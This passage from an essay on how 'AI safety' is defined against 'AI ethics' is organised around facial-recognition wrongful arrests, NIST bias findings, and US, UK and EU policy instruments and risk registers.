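The best-known case began in 2018, when someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who had been nowhere near the shop. This account comes from the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, which gives Williams's side of the case.

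Detectives put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same poor footage, so she was repeating the software's comparison with the same picture. A detective then applied for a warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the match and the line-up were. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell.

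At first, Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports, he wanted an apology and a change in police policy. He sued in April 2021. In June 2024 Detroit settled without admitting liability and agreed to pay him $300,000, as reported by White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The other terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

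- Police may not arrest anyone or request a warrant on the basis of a face match, or of a match and a line-up together. They need further evidence that is independent and reliable.
- They also need an independent reason before they put someone in a line-up because of a match. The witness must have seen the crime, the officer running the line-up must not know which photo is the suspect's, and the photo that the search found can't be used.
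- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. Their report has to include the original probe image, any edits to it, and anything about it that makes the result less reliable.
- The department had to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a match led to an arrest or warrant, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.
- The city must train its officers and may not weaken these protections for four years, during which the court can enforce the agreement.

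The police directive attached to the settlement also limits searches to violent crimes and the most serious kind of home invasion. Under that rule, police could not have run a search for the man who took the watches.

These terms govern what officers do before and after a search, and none of them requires more accurate software. Under Dobbe's account of system safety, officers' practices are where to look for the fault. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, line-ups based only on a face match led to every wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit.

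Many other departments already have a rule that a face recognition match is only a lead, and officers have ignored it. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy in 2024 when they arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud at a bank he had not been in. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

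Detroit's rules may work better because a court can enforce them. The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests in the city between 2019 and 2023, and none since. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because these cases can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, and the ACLU added her to its list only in 2026.

### How many arrests, and of whom

Yu and Wessler listed 14 known cases in April 2026. By the end of June the ACLU had counted at least 15, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The new case was that of Jalil Richardson. Police arrested him in North Carolina over a stolen car in Florida, although time cards showed he had been at work. He was held for 86 days and told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied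 that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

Osorio is not among those 15, so his case would bring the total to at least 16. The Federation of American Scientists reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

Both organisations say most of the people arrested were Black, but neither gives an exact breakdown. At least three were white: Dillon, Kimberlee Williams, and Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent about six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota. Roughly one in seven Americans is Black, so even a bare majority far exceeds their share of the population.

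We can't tell from these figures how often the software leads to a wrongful arrest, or how much more often it does so for Black people, because nobody knows how many searches police run on suspects of each race. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using face matches in the first five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Sixteen known errors nationwide is very few by comparison, but there have almost certainly been more, because a case usually becomes public only when the police disclose the search and the person arrested has a good alibi and finds a lawyer.

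### What tests of the software have found

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the study that made the subject famous, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, which showed that a program can be accurate on average and still do very badly for one group. The study did not measure how often software mistakes one person for another, which is a different task.

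In December 2019, NIST published a study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. It found that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. The civil-liberties blog Privacy SOS quotes the study's finding that in one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others, with higher rates for Asian and Black people than for white people.

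Those results are now old. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, argued that recent improvements had shown that the disparities came largely from a couple of technical issues. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, says that the top-ranked algorithms now perform very similarly across groups.

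Differences in false match rates between demographic groups depend heavily on the algorithm, according to NIST's explanation of its current results, updated in December 2025. In its examples of searches against a large gallery, one algorithm produced false matches about 19 times more often for West African women than for East European women, and about 200 times more often for East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

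NIST cautions against applying these ratios to other galleries. Its test gallery included 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women, and a larger group gives the software more chances to find a wrong match. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the software confuses people only with others of the same sex and region, adjusting for group size reduces the 200-fold difference to about 60 and raises the 19-fold difference to about 50.

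Defenders of face recognition often point out that the differences between groups are small in absolute terms. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false matches are often more than 100 times as common for the worst-served group as for the best-served, while the absolute gap in performance is often below 1 per cent. For example, if the false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point. That hardly matters when a phone checks whether a face is its owner's. But if police compare a face with 100,000 others from the same group, the first rate produces about one false match and the second about 100.

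Poor lighting or a badly placed camera mostly makes face recognition software miss true matches. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches happen even with excellent photos when an algorithm generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another. One possible cause is that the images used to train the algorithm included too few people from that group.

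### Why better software can still produce unequal arrests

Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white residents, and its police use an algorithm that is equally accurate for both. For each group $g$, let $n_g$ be the number of searches for suspects from that group, $e_g$ the chance that a search makes officers pursue an innocent person, and $c_g$ the chance that later checks fail to clear that person. The expected number of wrongful arrests is

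$$W_g = n_g \times e_g \times c_g$$

If police run 800 searches for Black suspects and 200 for white suspects, $e_g$ is 1 per cent and $c_g$ is one half, they can expect to wrongly arrest four Black people and one white person. If an upgrade halves the software's error rate, the expected numbers fall to 2 Black people and 0.5 white people. That is an improvement, but a Black resident is still four times as likely as a white one to be wrongly arrested.

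Whether the remaining difference is unjust depends partly on why police ran more searches for Black suspects. They may have had footage of more crimes with Black suspects, or they may have put more cameras in Black neighbourhoods. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid did something like the latter. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2012 and 2020 the chain used face matching mainly in disproportionately non-white areas, and that bad matches led its staff to confront customers as shoplifters and to search an eleven-year-old girl.

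The set of photos that a face recognition system searches can also make arrests unequal. A mugshot database contains people whom police have arrested, including those they arrested without good reason. If police have arrested one group more often, the database will contain more people who resemble a culprit from that group, even when the culprit isn't in it.

The laboratory figures also come from better conditions than police work in. NIST's demographic test used well-lit, visa-style portraits as search images. Investigators have searched with a phone photo of a screen and, in the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail in Missouri, a grainy picture of a hooded and partly hidden face. Departments may also lack the best software. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother show broad and lasting gains in accuracy but list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

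Better software could make some errors harder to catch. A more accurate algorithm will put the culprit at the top of the list more often when his photo is in the gallery. When it isn't, the algorithm may find a more convincing lookalike, and officers and witnesses will be more likely to believe that the lookalike did it.

### Whose danger counts as safety

The people in these cases had little influence over AI research or policy, whereas a takeover would reach the executives, researchers and officials who decide what the field works on. Some people suspect that a harm gets called "safety" when it could happen to the people who set the agenda, and "ethics" when it happens to someone else. If so, the boundary would be arbitrary, because it would depend on the victim's social position.

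*AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023 by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, raises a related question about who sets research priorities. Lazar and Nelson noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers. This is a weaker claim than the one about victims, since an agenda can leave things out because engineers wrote it, whether or not they care mainly about dangers to themselves.

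In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argues that people who care about present harms should be wary of the word "safety" even when it is defined broadly enough to include those harms. His argument relies on *The First Civil Right*, a history of American prisons by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's account, this made violence by the police and prisons look legitimate as long as it followed the rules. Reforms meant to modernise the police helped the prison system grow.

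Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly restrict people to asking for audits and standards, when they might want to ask whether anyone should use a system at all. The Detroit settlement is the sort of procedural reform he describes, with forms, signatures and training, and it lets the police keep their software. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition altogether.

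But the settlement also forbids almost everything that led to Williams's arrest, which is hard to call a distraction. Treating something as a safety problem doesn't rule out a ban, either. Aviation regulators mostly do inspections and paperwork, but they can also ground an aircraft. Chen's history is a reason to make sure an AI safety body has a similar power, which matters much more than what the body is called.

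The claim about victims is easier to test because it predicts how people will classify particular harms, but some of its predictions are wrong. Häggström's list of ethics topics includes deepfakes and intellectual property, though film stars and bestselling authors complain about both. An engineered pathogen would probably kill more poor people than rich ones, as epidemics often do, yet nearly everyone calls it a safety problem. The severity of the harm explains these classifications better than the victims' influence does.

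### What studies of risk perception can show

Research on how people judge danger seems at first to support the claim. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) analysed a survey in which 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans rated hazards such as nuclear waste. White men rated the risks lower than everyone else did. Non-white men and women gave similar ratings.

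The difference came mostly from about 30 per cent of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. They tended to have more education and income, to be more conservative, and to trust institutions more than other people did. The researchers suggested that power, status and trust strongly affect how people perceive risk. Someone who helps to run a technology, profits from it and expects the authorities to treat him well has less reason to fear it. Many people who have never worried about being misidentified by facial recognition would fit that description.

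Later work complicated this explanation. *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reported a new national survey in which white men again stood apart, but their difference from others was more complex than it had first appeared. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) drew on a survey of about 1,800 Americans about environmental dangers, guns and abortion. It concluded that the pattern reflects the scepticism of white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who dismiss claims of danger that threaten activities important to their identity. On this account, a man who loves hunting may play down the risks of guns regardless of his own risk of being shot.

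None of these studies asked about AI, and their main result does not fit people who worry about AI takeover. The men who stood out worried less about hazards in general, so if they ran AI safety research, they would presumably be unconcerned about takeover as well as wrongful arrests. They sound more like the "tech right" than like people who want to halt AI. If Aaronson was right that many alignment researchers are libertarians, those researchers are worried about a technology that people with individualistic values would normally defend.

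An explanation that attributes worry to vanity and lack of worry to privilege could fit almost any result. This weakens the reply that takeover is a special case because it makes technologists feel important, while wrongful arrests make them look careless, though that may be true of some people.

Privileged people worry about takeover, but it would also harm people who have no influence over AI research. Extinction would kill Robert Williams and his daughters along with everyone at OpenAI, and a milder takeover might be worst for people who already have little protection. Still, people who all face takeover can reasonably disagree about priorities if some of them also face another danger. For example, if all the money goes to preventing takeover, a man who could lose his job and his children because of a camera has more to lose than most researchers do.

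Biometric Update's report on Dillon suggests a better test. It speculates that more wrongful arrests of people who aren't Black could weaken the argument that the technology is biased but provoke more outrage among policymakers. If legislators started calling face matching a safety problem only after white people were wrongly jailed, that would be good evidence that the victims' identity affects the label. Nobody seems to have studied this yet.

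The case for giving affected people a say doesn't depend on the outcome. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes a workshop at Stanford where safety and ethics researchers discussed ways to do it. A researcher from Anthropic presented rules for a language model that members of the public had helped to write. These rules did modestly better on tests of bias than rules written by researchers. A team from Google DeepMind had asked focus groups from marginalised communities to draft rules for how models should behave.

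People who have suffered a failure may also know of weaknesses that a general audit would miss. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that Kimberlee Williams wants Maryland to bar police from relying on face searches run by outsiders. The search that put her in jail came from a stranger on an email list, so testing the police's own software would have given an engineer no reason to propose that rule.

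## How governments define safety in AI laws and institutes

Kimberlee Williams's rule would protect people equally well whether Maryland put it in a policing law, a privacy law or an AI safety law. But officials who set up a safety institute, or write extra duties for "safety-impacting" software, have to define safety, and their definition determines which systems other officials test. American, British and European officials have defined it differently, and the Americans and British have since changed their definitions.

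### Safety and rights in American federal policy

In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles with no legal force. The principle headed "Safe and Effective Systems" begins, "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." A separate principle deals with algorithmic discrimination, but Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the safety principle as broad enough to cover discrimination and bias too. The Blueprint's own examples support this reading. One example of an unsafe or ineffective system is a policing algorithm that learned from earlier arrests and so kept sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere. Dobbe uses the same kind of feedback loop to explain discrimination.

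Wang contrasts the Blueprint with SB 1047, a California bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and enormous financial losses and was awaiting the governor's decision when his essay appeared. A model could meet one document's standard of safety but fail the other's. Wang calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something that different groups can work on together without agreeing exactly what it is. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which ranged from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity.

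A loose word helps a president who wants many groups to support an order. It is less helpful to an official who has to decide whether a particular program needs testing, and in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which makes rules for federal agencies, tried to be more exact. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as memo M-24-10, created two categories:

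- *Safety-impacting AI* produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.
- *Rights-impacting AI* is "a principal basis for a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity". The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.

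This definition is close to the kind-of-harm test and has no threshold for severe harm like those the companies use. OMB counted occupational hazards, harassment and damage to mental health as safety matters, so a machine that seriously injured one worker would qualify.

OMB also listed uses that agencies had to presume belonged to each category. The safety list included controlling a power grid and developing biological agents, while the rights list included screening job applicants and matching suspects' faces. These placements fit ordinary usage. The safety list also covered the gun detector, because it included "detecting the presence of dangerous weapons".

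But OMB put detecting gunshots on the rights list. A camera that mistakes a snack bag for a gun and a microphone that mistakes a backfiring car for a shot can both cause armed police to arrive expecting a gunman. It is hard to see why the two devices should be in different categories. OMB did let the categories overlap, though. Both lists contain the same entry, word for word, on medical uses, including diagnosis and the choice of treatment. That makes sense, since a program that overlooks heart attacks in women endangers their lives and also denies them equal care.

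For both categories, agencies had to test the AI in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, monitor it, and train its operators. The training had to address *automation bias*, people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and ignore evidence against them. Officers who arrested someone on little more than a face match seem to have shown this bias.

Agencies that used rights-impacting AI also had to compare its performance across demographic groups, consult the communities it affected, and tell people when it contributed to a decision against them. They had to offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out. The safety label therefore brought less protection here than the rights label, the opposite of what many critics of the boundary would expect. An agency that treated a gun detector only as safety-impacting would have had to measure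 how often it raised false alarms, but not whether those alarms fell mostly on Black students.

The memo made exceptions for law enforcement. Agencies did not have to let people opt out of the use of AI in a criminal investigation, and they could delay telling a suspect about the AI until a later stage, such as before the trial. Even late disclosure would help someone in Kimberlee Williams's position, whose lawyer could then question the search. But the memo applied only to federal agencies, so it never bound the local police forces that made most of the known wrongful arrests.

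### One category in place of two

In April 2025, three months after President Trump took office, OMB's new director replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two categories into *high-impact AI*. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on anything in a single list that includes civil rights, access to housing and employment, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. Weapon detection now appears in the same entry as the identification of criminal suspects.

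The merger has a practical advantage. An analyst told IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that agencies would probably find the new system significantly easier, because they have to make only one determination about each use. It also looks like what opponents of the boundary want, since the same rules now cover a crashed drone and a biased hiring decision. But the duties changed as well as the categories:

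| Duty | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare performance across demographic groups | No | Yes | Not specifically |
| Tell people about a decision against them | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Offer human review or appeal | No | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Offer a way to opt out | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
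| Consult the public | No | Yes, including affected communities | Users and the public can send feedback |

People affected by safety systems gained a chance to appeal, while people affected by hiring or policing systems kept theirs but lost most of their other special protections. An appeal is also less useful to someone who never learns that software was involved.

The wording on discrimination became narrower too. OMB's 2024 list of sources of risk included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". Vought's version covers only outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". A face matcher that makes far more false matches for one racial group has a discriminatory effect even if nobody designed it to consider race, but lawyers could dispute whether it discriminates on the basis of race. The new memo also omits automation bias, though agencies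 must still train operators to interpret the AI's output.

Lynne Parker, a White House science official, said the changes would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much survived, including the chief AI officers, the governance boards and the public inventories of how agencies use AI. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system if they can't properly reduce its risks, and their impact assessments must cover civil rights and plans for preventing unlawful discrimination. Even so, the new memo shows that putting discrimination and physical danger in one category doesn't guarantee that both will get the stronger set of rules.

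The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, described its field as including risks to individual rights as well as to national security and public safety. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Albergotti had worried in 2024 that a broad meaning of safety would attract political hostility and damage work on bioweapons. The renamed center kept that work, but individual rights disappeared from its stated priorities.

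### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

State laws can bind private employers, unlike OMB's memos. In 2024 Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state law on AI, SB 24-205, which mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination. Companies that developed or used AI for important decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Companies using the AI would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

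None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations, and in May 2026 he signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that it drops all four duties. The Colorado General Assembly titled the new law *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, a title that mentions neither safety nor discrimination.

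From January 2027, a company that uses such technology to help make an important decision must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's part in it. On request, the company must let that person correct inaccurate personal data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, have a trained reviewer reconsider the case. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must not simply defer to it.

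Under these rules, a woman rejected by a biased hiring model would learn that software had scored her and could ask a person to reconsider the decision. But Jones Walker notes that the right of correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the model takes ten points off every woman's score, she can correct the date of her degree but not the deduction. The reviewer might overrule the result in her case without noticing that the model also deducts points from every other woman.

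Discrimination itself remains illegal. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* explains that the new law sets out how courts may divide fault between the developer and the user of a system when someone sues for discrimination under existing state law. The new law no longer includes the general duty to look for discrimination before it hurts anyone. Work to meet that duty was AI safety by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning organisation, uses the word similarly. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* counts the duty to avoid discrimination among the "safety and testing requirements" that legislators removed.

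Other states mostly use "safety" for different problems. National Law Review identifies two tracks in state legislation, and Colorado's law fits neither. Laws on one track regulate catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois passed in July 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Laws on the other track regulate particular products and include rules on chatbot safety to protect children. Legislators therefore apply the word to a teenager's conversations with a chatbot as well as to catastrophes.

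The law's final form is still uncertain. The attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026, with comments due by 26 October. At the request of both sides in a lawsuit, a federal court has temporarily barred him from starting enforcement, so companies could have to comply in January before anyone can penalise violations.

### From safety to security in Britain

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. Nelson's claim that the institute had narrowed safety to technical problems with future systems may describe its practice, but it doesn't match this stated purpose.

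In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

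Kyle's reason was that his department was already dealing with those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which backs sociotechnical ways of tackling bias, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI "safely and responsibly". He presented the change as a division of labour and as what the public expects from an organisation of this kind. He did not claim that bias was unimportant or unrelated to safety.

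This is a reasonable argument, and it works for the American workplace-safety agency because a separate agency with its own powers deals with discrimination. But a programme that supports new ideas for reducing bias does not replace a team of scientists who test the most advanced models before public release. A model that gives worse medical advice to some groups might pass every security test, and the letter doesn't identify who would look for the fault. The AI Security Institute has since moved and now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, so if the fairness work has stayed in Kyle's old department, the institute and the fairness work now answer to different ministers.

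Accounts at the time differed on how much had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change", along with objections from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the move a significant departure from the original mandate. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press its focus had been on security from the start. If he and Kyle were right about the institute's daily work, as they may well have been, it had never done much about the social harms that the government mentioned when it opened.

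The British boundary is not based on severity either. Fraud, like wrongful arrest, usually ruins its victims one at a time. Wang recalls that at the time of the 2023 AI summit, the US vice president asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. The British institute's interest in crime could cover a case like that. It would be less likely to cover Robert Williams's case, because the people who harmed him were police officers doing their jobs.

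Most of the risks Kyle listed come from criminals and hostile states, while much of what people call bias comes from employers, banks and public authorities. Brian Chen's warning about safety as protection from "lawless violence" therefore fits the British institute better than the Detroit settlement. But Kyle also wrote in the letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", without any malicious user, and that the country must not ignore them. Loss of control thus stayed within the security institute's remit even though it would be unintended. Bias is usually unintended too, so intention can't explain why loss of control stayed in the remit and bias didn't.

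### One set of duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims at "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". The Act lists safety and rights separately, so it doesn't call discrimination a safety problem. But it mostly uses the same rules to protect safety and rights.

The strictest ordinary rules apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety parts in products that European law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are on a list of sensitive uses that includes both software that helps keep the water supply running safely and software that ranks job applicants. Developers of all these systems have much the same duties, including managing risks, checking data quality and designing the system so that people can oversee it. They must also report *serious incidents*, which include deaths and breaches of the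 laws that protect fundamental rights.

The Act does give rights a few extra protections, as OMB did in 2024. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most systems on the high-risk list, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions. Neither rule applies to software for critical infrastructure. The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the Baltimore County gun detector, because the list includes neither weapon detection nor school security.

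The Act bans some police uses of AI. Officers may not use it to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. They also may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

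The search that led police to Robert Williams used an old recording, not live video. The Act treats such searches as high-risk instead of banning them. It generally requires permission for them too, but not when police first identify a suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime, so a search like the one in Detroit might need none. Two competent people would have to confirm the match separately, unless national or European law exempts the police because the requirement would be disproportionate.

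The Act also forbids officers from making a decision that legally harms a person based solely on such a match. This rule resembles the Detroit settlement but is weaker in one important way, because Detroit's police need further independent evidence even if a witness has picked the suspect out of a line-up. In Europe, a police lawyer could argue that an arrest was not based solely on the software if a witness had also picked out the suspect.

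The bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not started. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed both dates, as a National Law Review report that month explained:

| What the rules cover | New starting date |
|---|---|
| New bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
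| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay affects more than the ethics part of the Act, since it applies to a faulty control system at a waterworks as much as to a biased hiring model. The latest date applies to AI inside physical products, where the danger is mostly to life and health.

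### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

That delay did not affect the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These rules use the idea of *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the damage must be able to spread on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

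One employer's hiring model can't pose a systemic risk under this definition, however unfair it is. But if thousands of employers ranked applicants with the same general-purpose model, and it favoured men, the discrimination might qualify. The Act's preamble supports this reading, because it lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk, alongside models that copy themselves.

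The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, tells developers how they can comply. Its chapter on safety and security separates four risks from all others. Developers who sign the Code must always treat these four as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

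For risks outside the Code's main list, developers have to consider whether their model creates a systemic risk. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination. So a developer has to assess loss of control in every case, but assesses discrimination fully only if it first concludes that the risk is systemic. The Code's first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list with loss of control.

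The difference affects what companies do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet European law, uses the same four categories of severe harm as the Code. A company could add discrimination to such a framework, but the Code gives it little reason to.

A defender of the Code can reply that a division of labour makes sense here too. The high-risk rules deal with discrimination in hiring and policing, and older equality laws already forbid much of it, whereas no other European law deals with a model that escapes its developer's control. This argument is stronger than the similar one in Britain because the high-risk rules are detailed and carry penalties. But those rules do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a victim of a biased model has to rely on equality laws mostly written before such models existed, and under those laws the victim generally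 has to notice the discrimination and complain.

### Bias in the International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries at the 2023 summit in Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a shared scientific account of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

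The 2025 edition had three sections on malfunctions, covering unreliability, bias and loss of control. A report with "safety" in its title thus grouped bias with takeover, because an AI system might show bias or take over without anyone wanting it to. This is the cause test, which usually puts the two together. A month later, Kyle told Parliament in a letter that the institute would not focus on bias. In the same letter, he cited this edition as his authority for taking the danger from the models themselves seriously.

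The second edition, published in February 2026, kept the three groups but had no section on bias. Its sections on malfunctions covered only unreliability and loss of control. Bengio and his colleagues had narrowed the report to what they called emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Algorithmic bias is an old problem by the field's standards, so its omission follows from the new scope and does not imply that anyone considered it less serious.

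There is a good case for that scope, since officials who already have plenty of research on biased software may get more from a report on dangers they have never encountered. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "net new" has a similar effect for a similar reason. But novelty is a poor guide to whether a problem still needs attention. When the second edition appeared, NIST had only recently updated its results on unequal false matches, and Jalil Richardson's 86 days in jail had not yet become public.

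## How public bodies rank risks that fall on different groups

Bengio and his colleagues chose what to cover partly by asking which risks were new. Officials who fund prevention more often ask how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They can turn the answers into a ranking in several ways, and the method they choose can decide whether a harm to a small or poor group gets any attention.

### Likelihood and impact in Britain's risk register

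The UK government publishes a National Risk Register of emergencies that could affect the whole country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks and linked scenarios, from heatwaves to an attack on a NATO ally.

For each risk, officials first describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of the event that is still plausible. They then estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for deliberate attacks, because attackers' plans can change quickly. A chance below 0.2 per cent scores 1, and one above 25 per cent scores 5.

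Next they score the damage in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine these into an overall impact score. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives examples of the scale:

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
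| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition appears to use the same bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" still means up to 200 deaths.

Finally, officials plot each risk on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. People often describe this method as likelihood times impact. Officials don't actually multiply the scores, but the grid has much the same effect, because each step up in likelihood is about five times the step below it, and so is each step up in deaths. If a risk scores $L$ for likelihood and $I$ for impact, and deaths determine its impact score, then

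$$\text{expected deaths} \propto 5^{L} \times 5^{I} = 5^{L+I}$$

A risk that scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact involves roughly as many expected deaths as one that scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact.

This doesn't hold at the top of the scale, where the highest band has no upper limit. A disaster that killed 1,001 people and one that killed everybody in Britain would both score 5. Someone who ranked risks by the grid alone would rank extinction level with a very bad industrial accident of the same likelihood, so this method doesn't support the argument that the expected harm from extinction is enormous.

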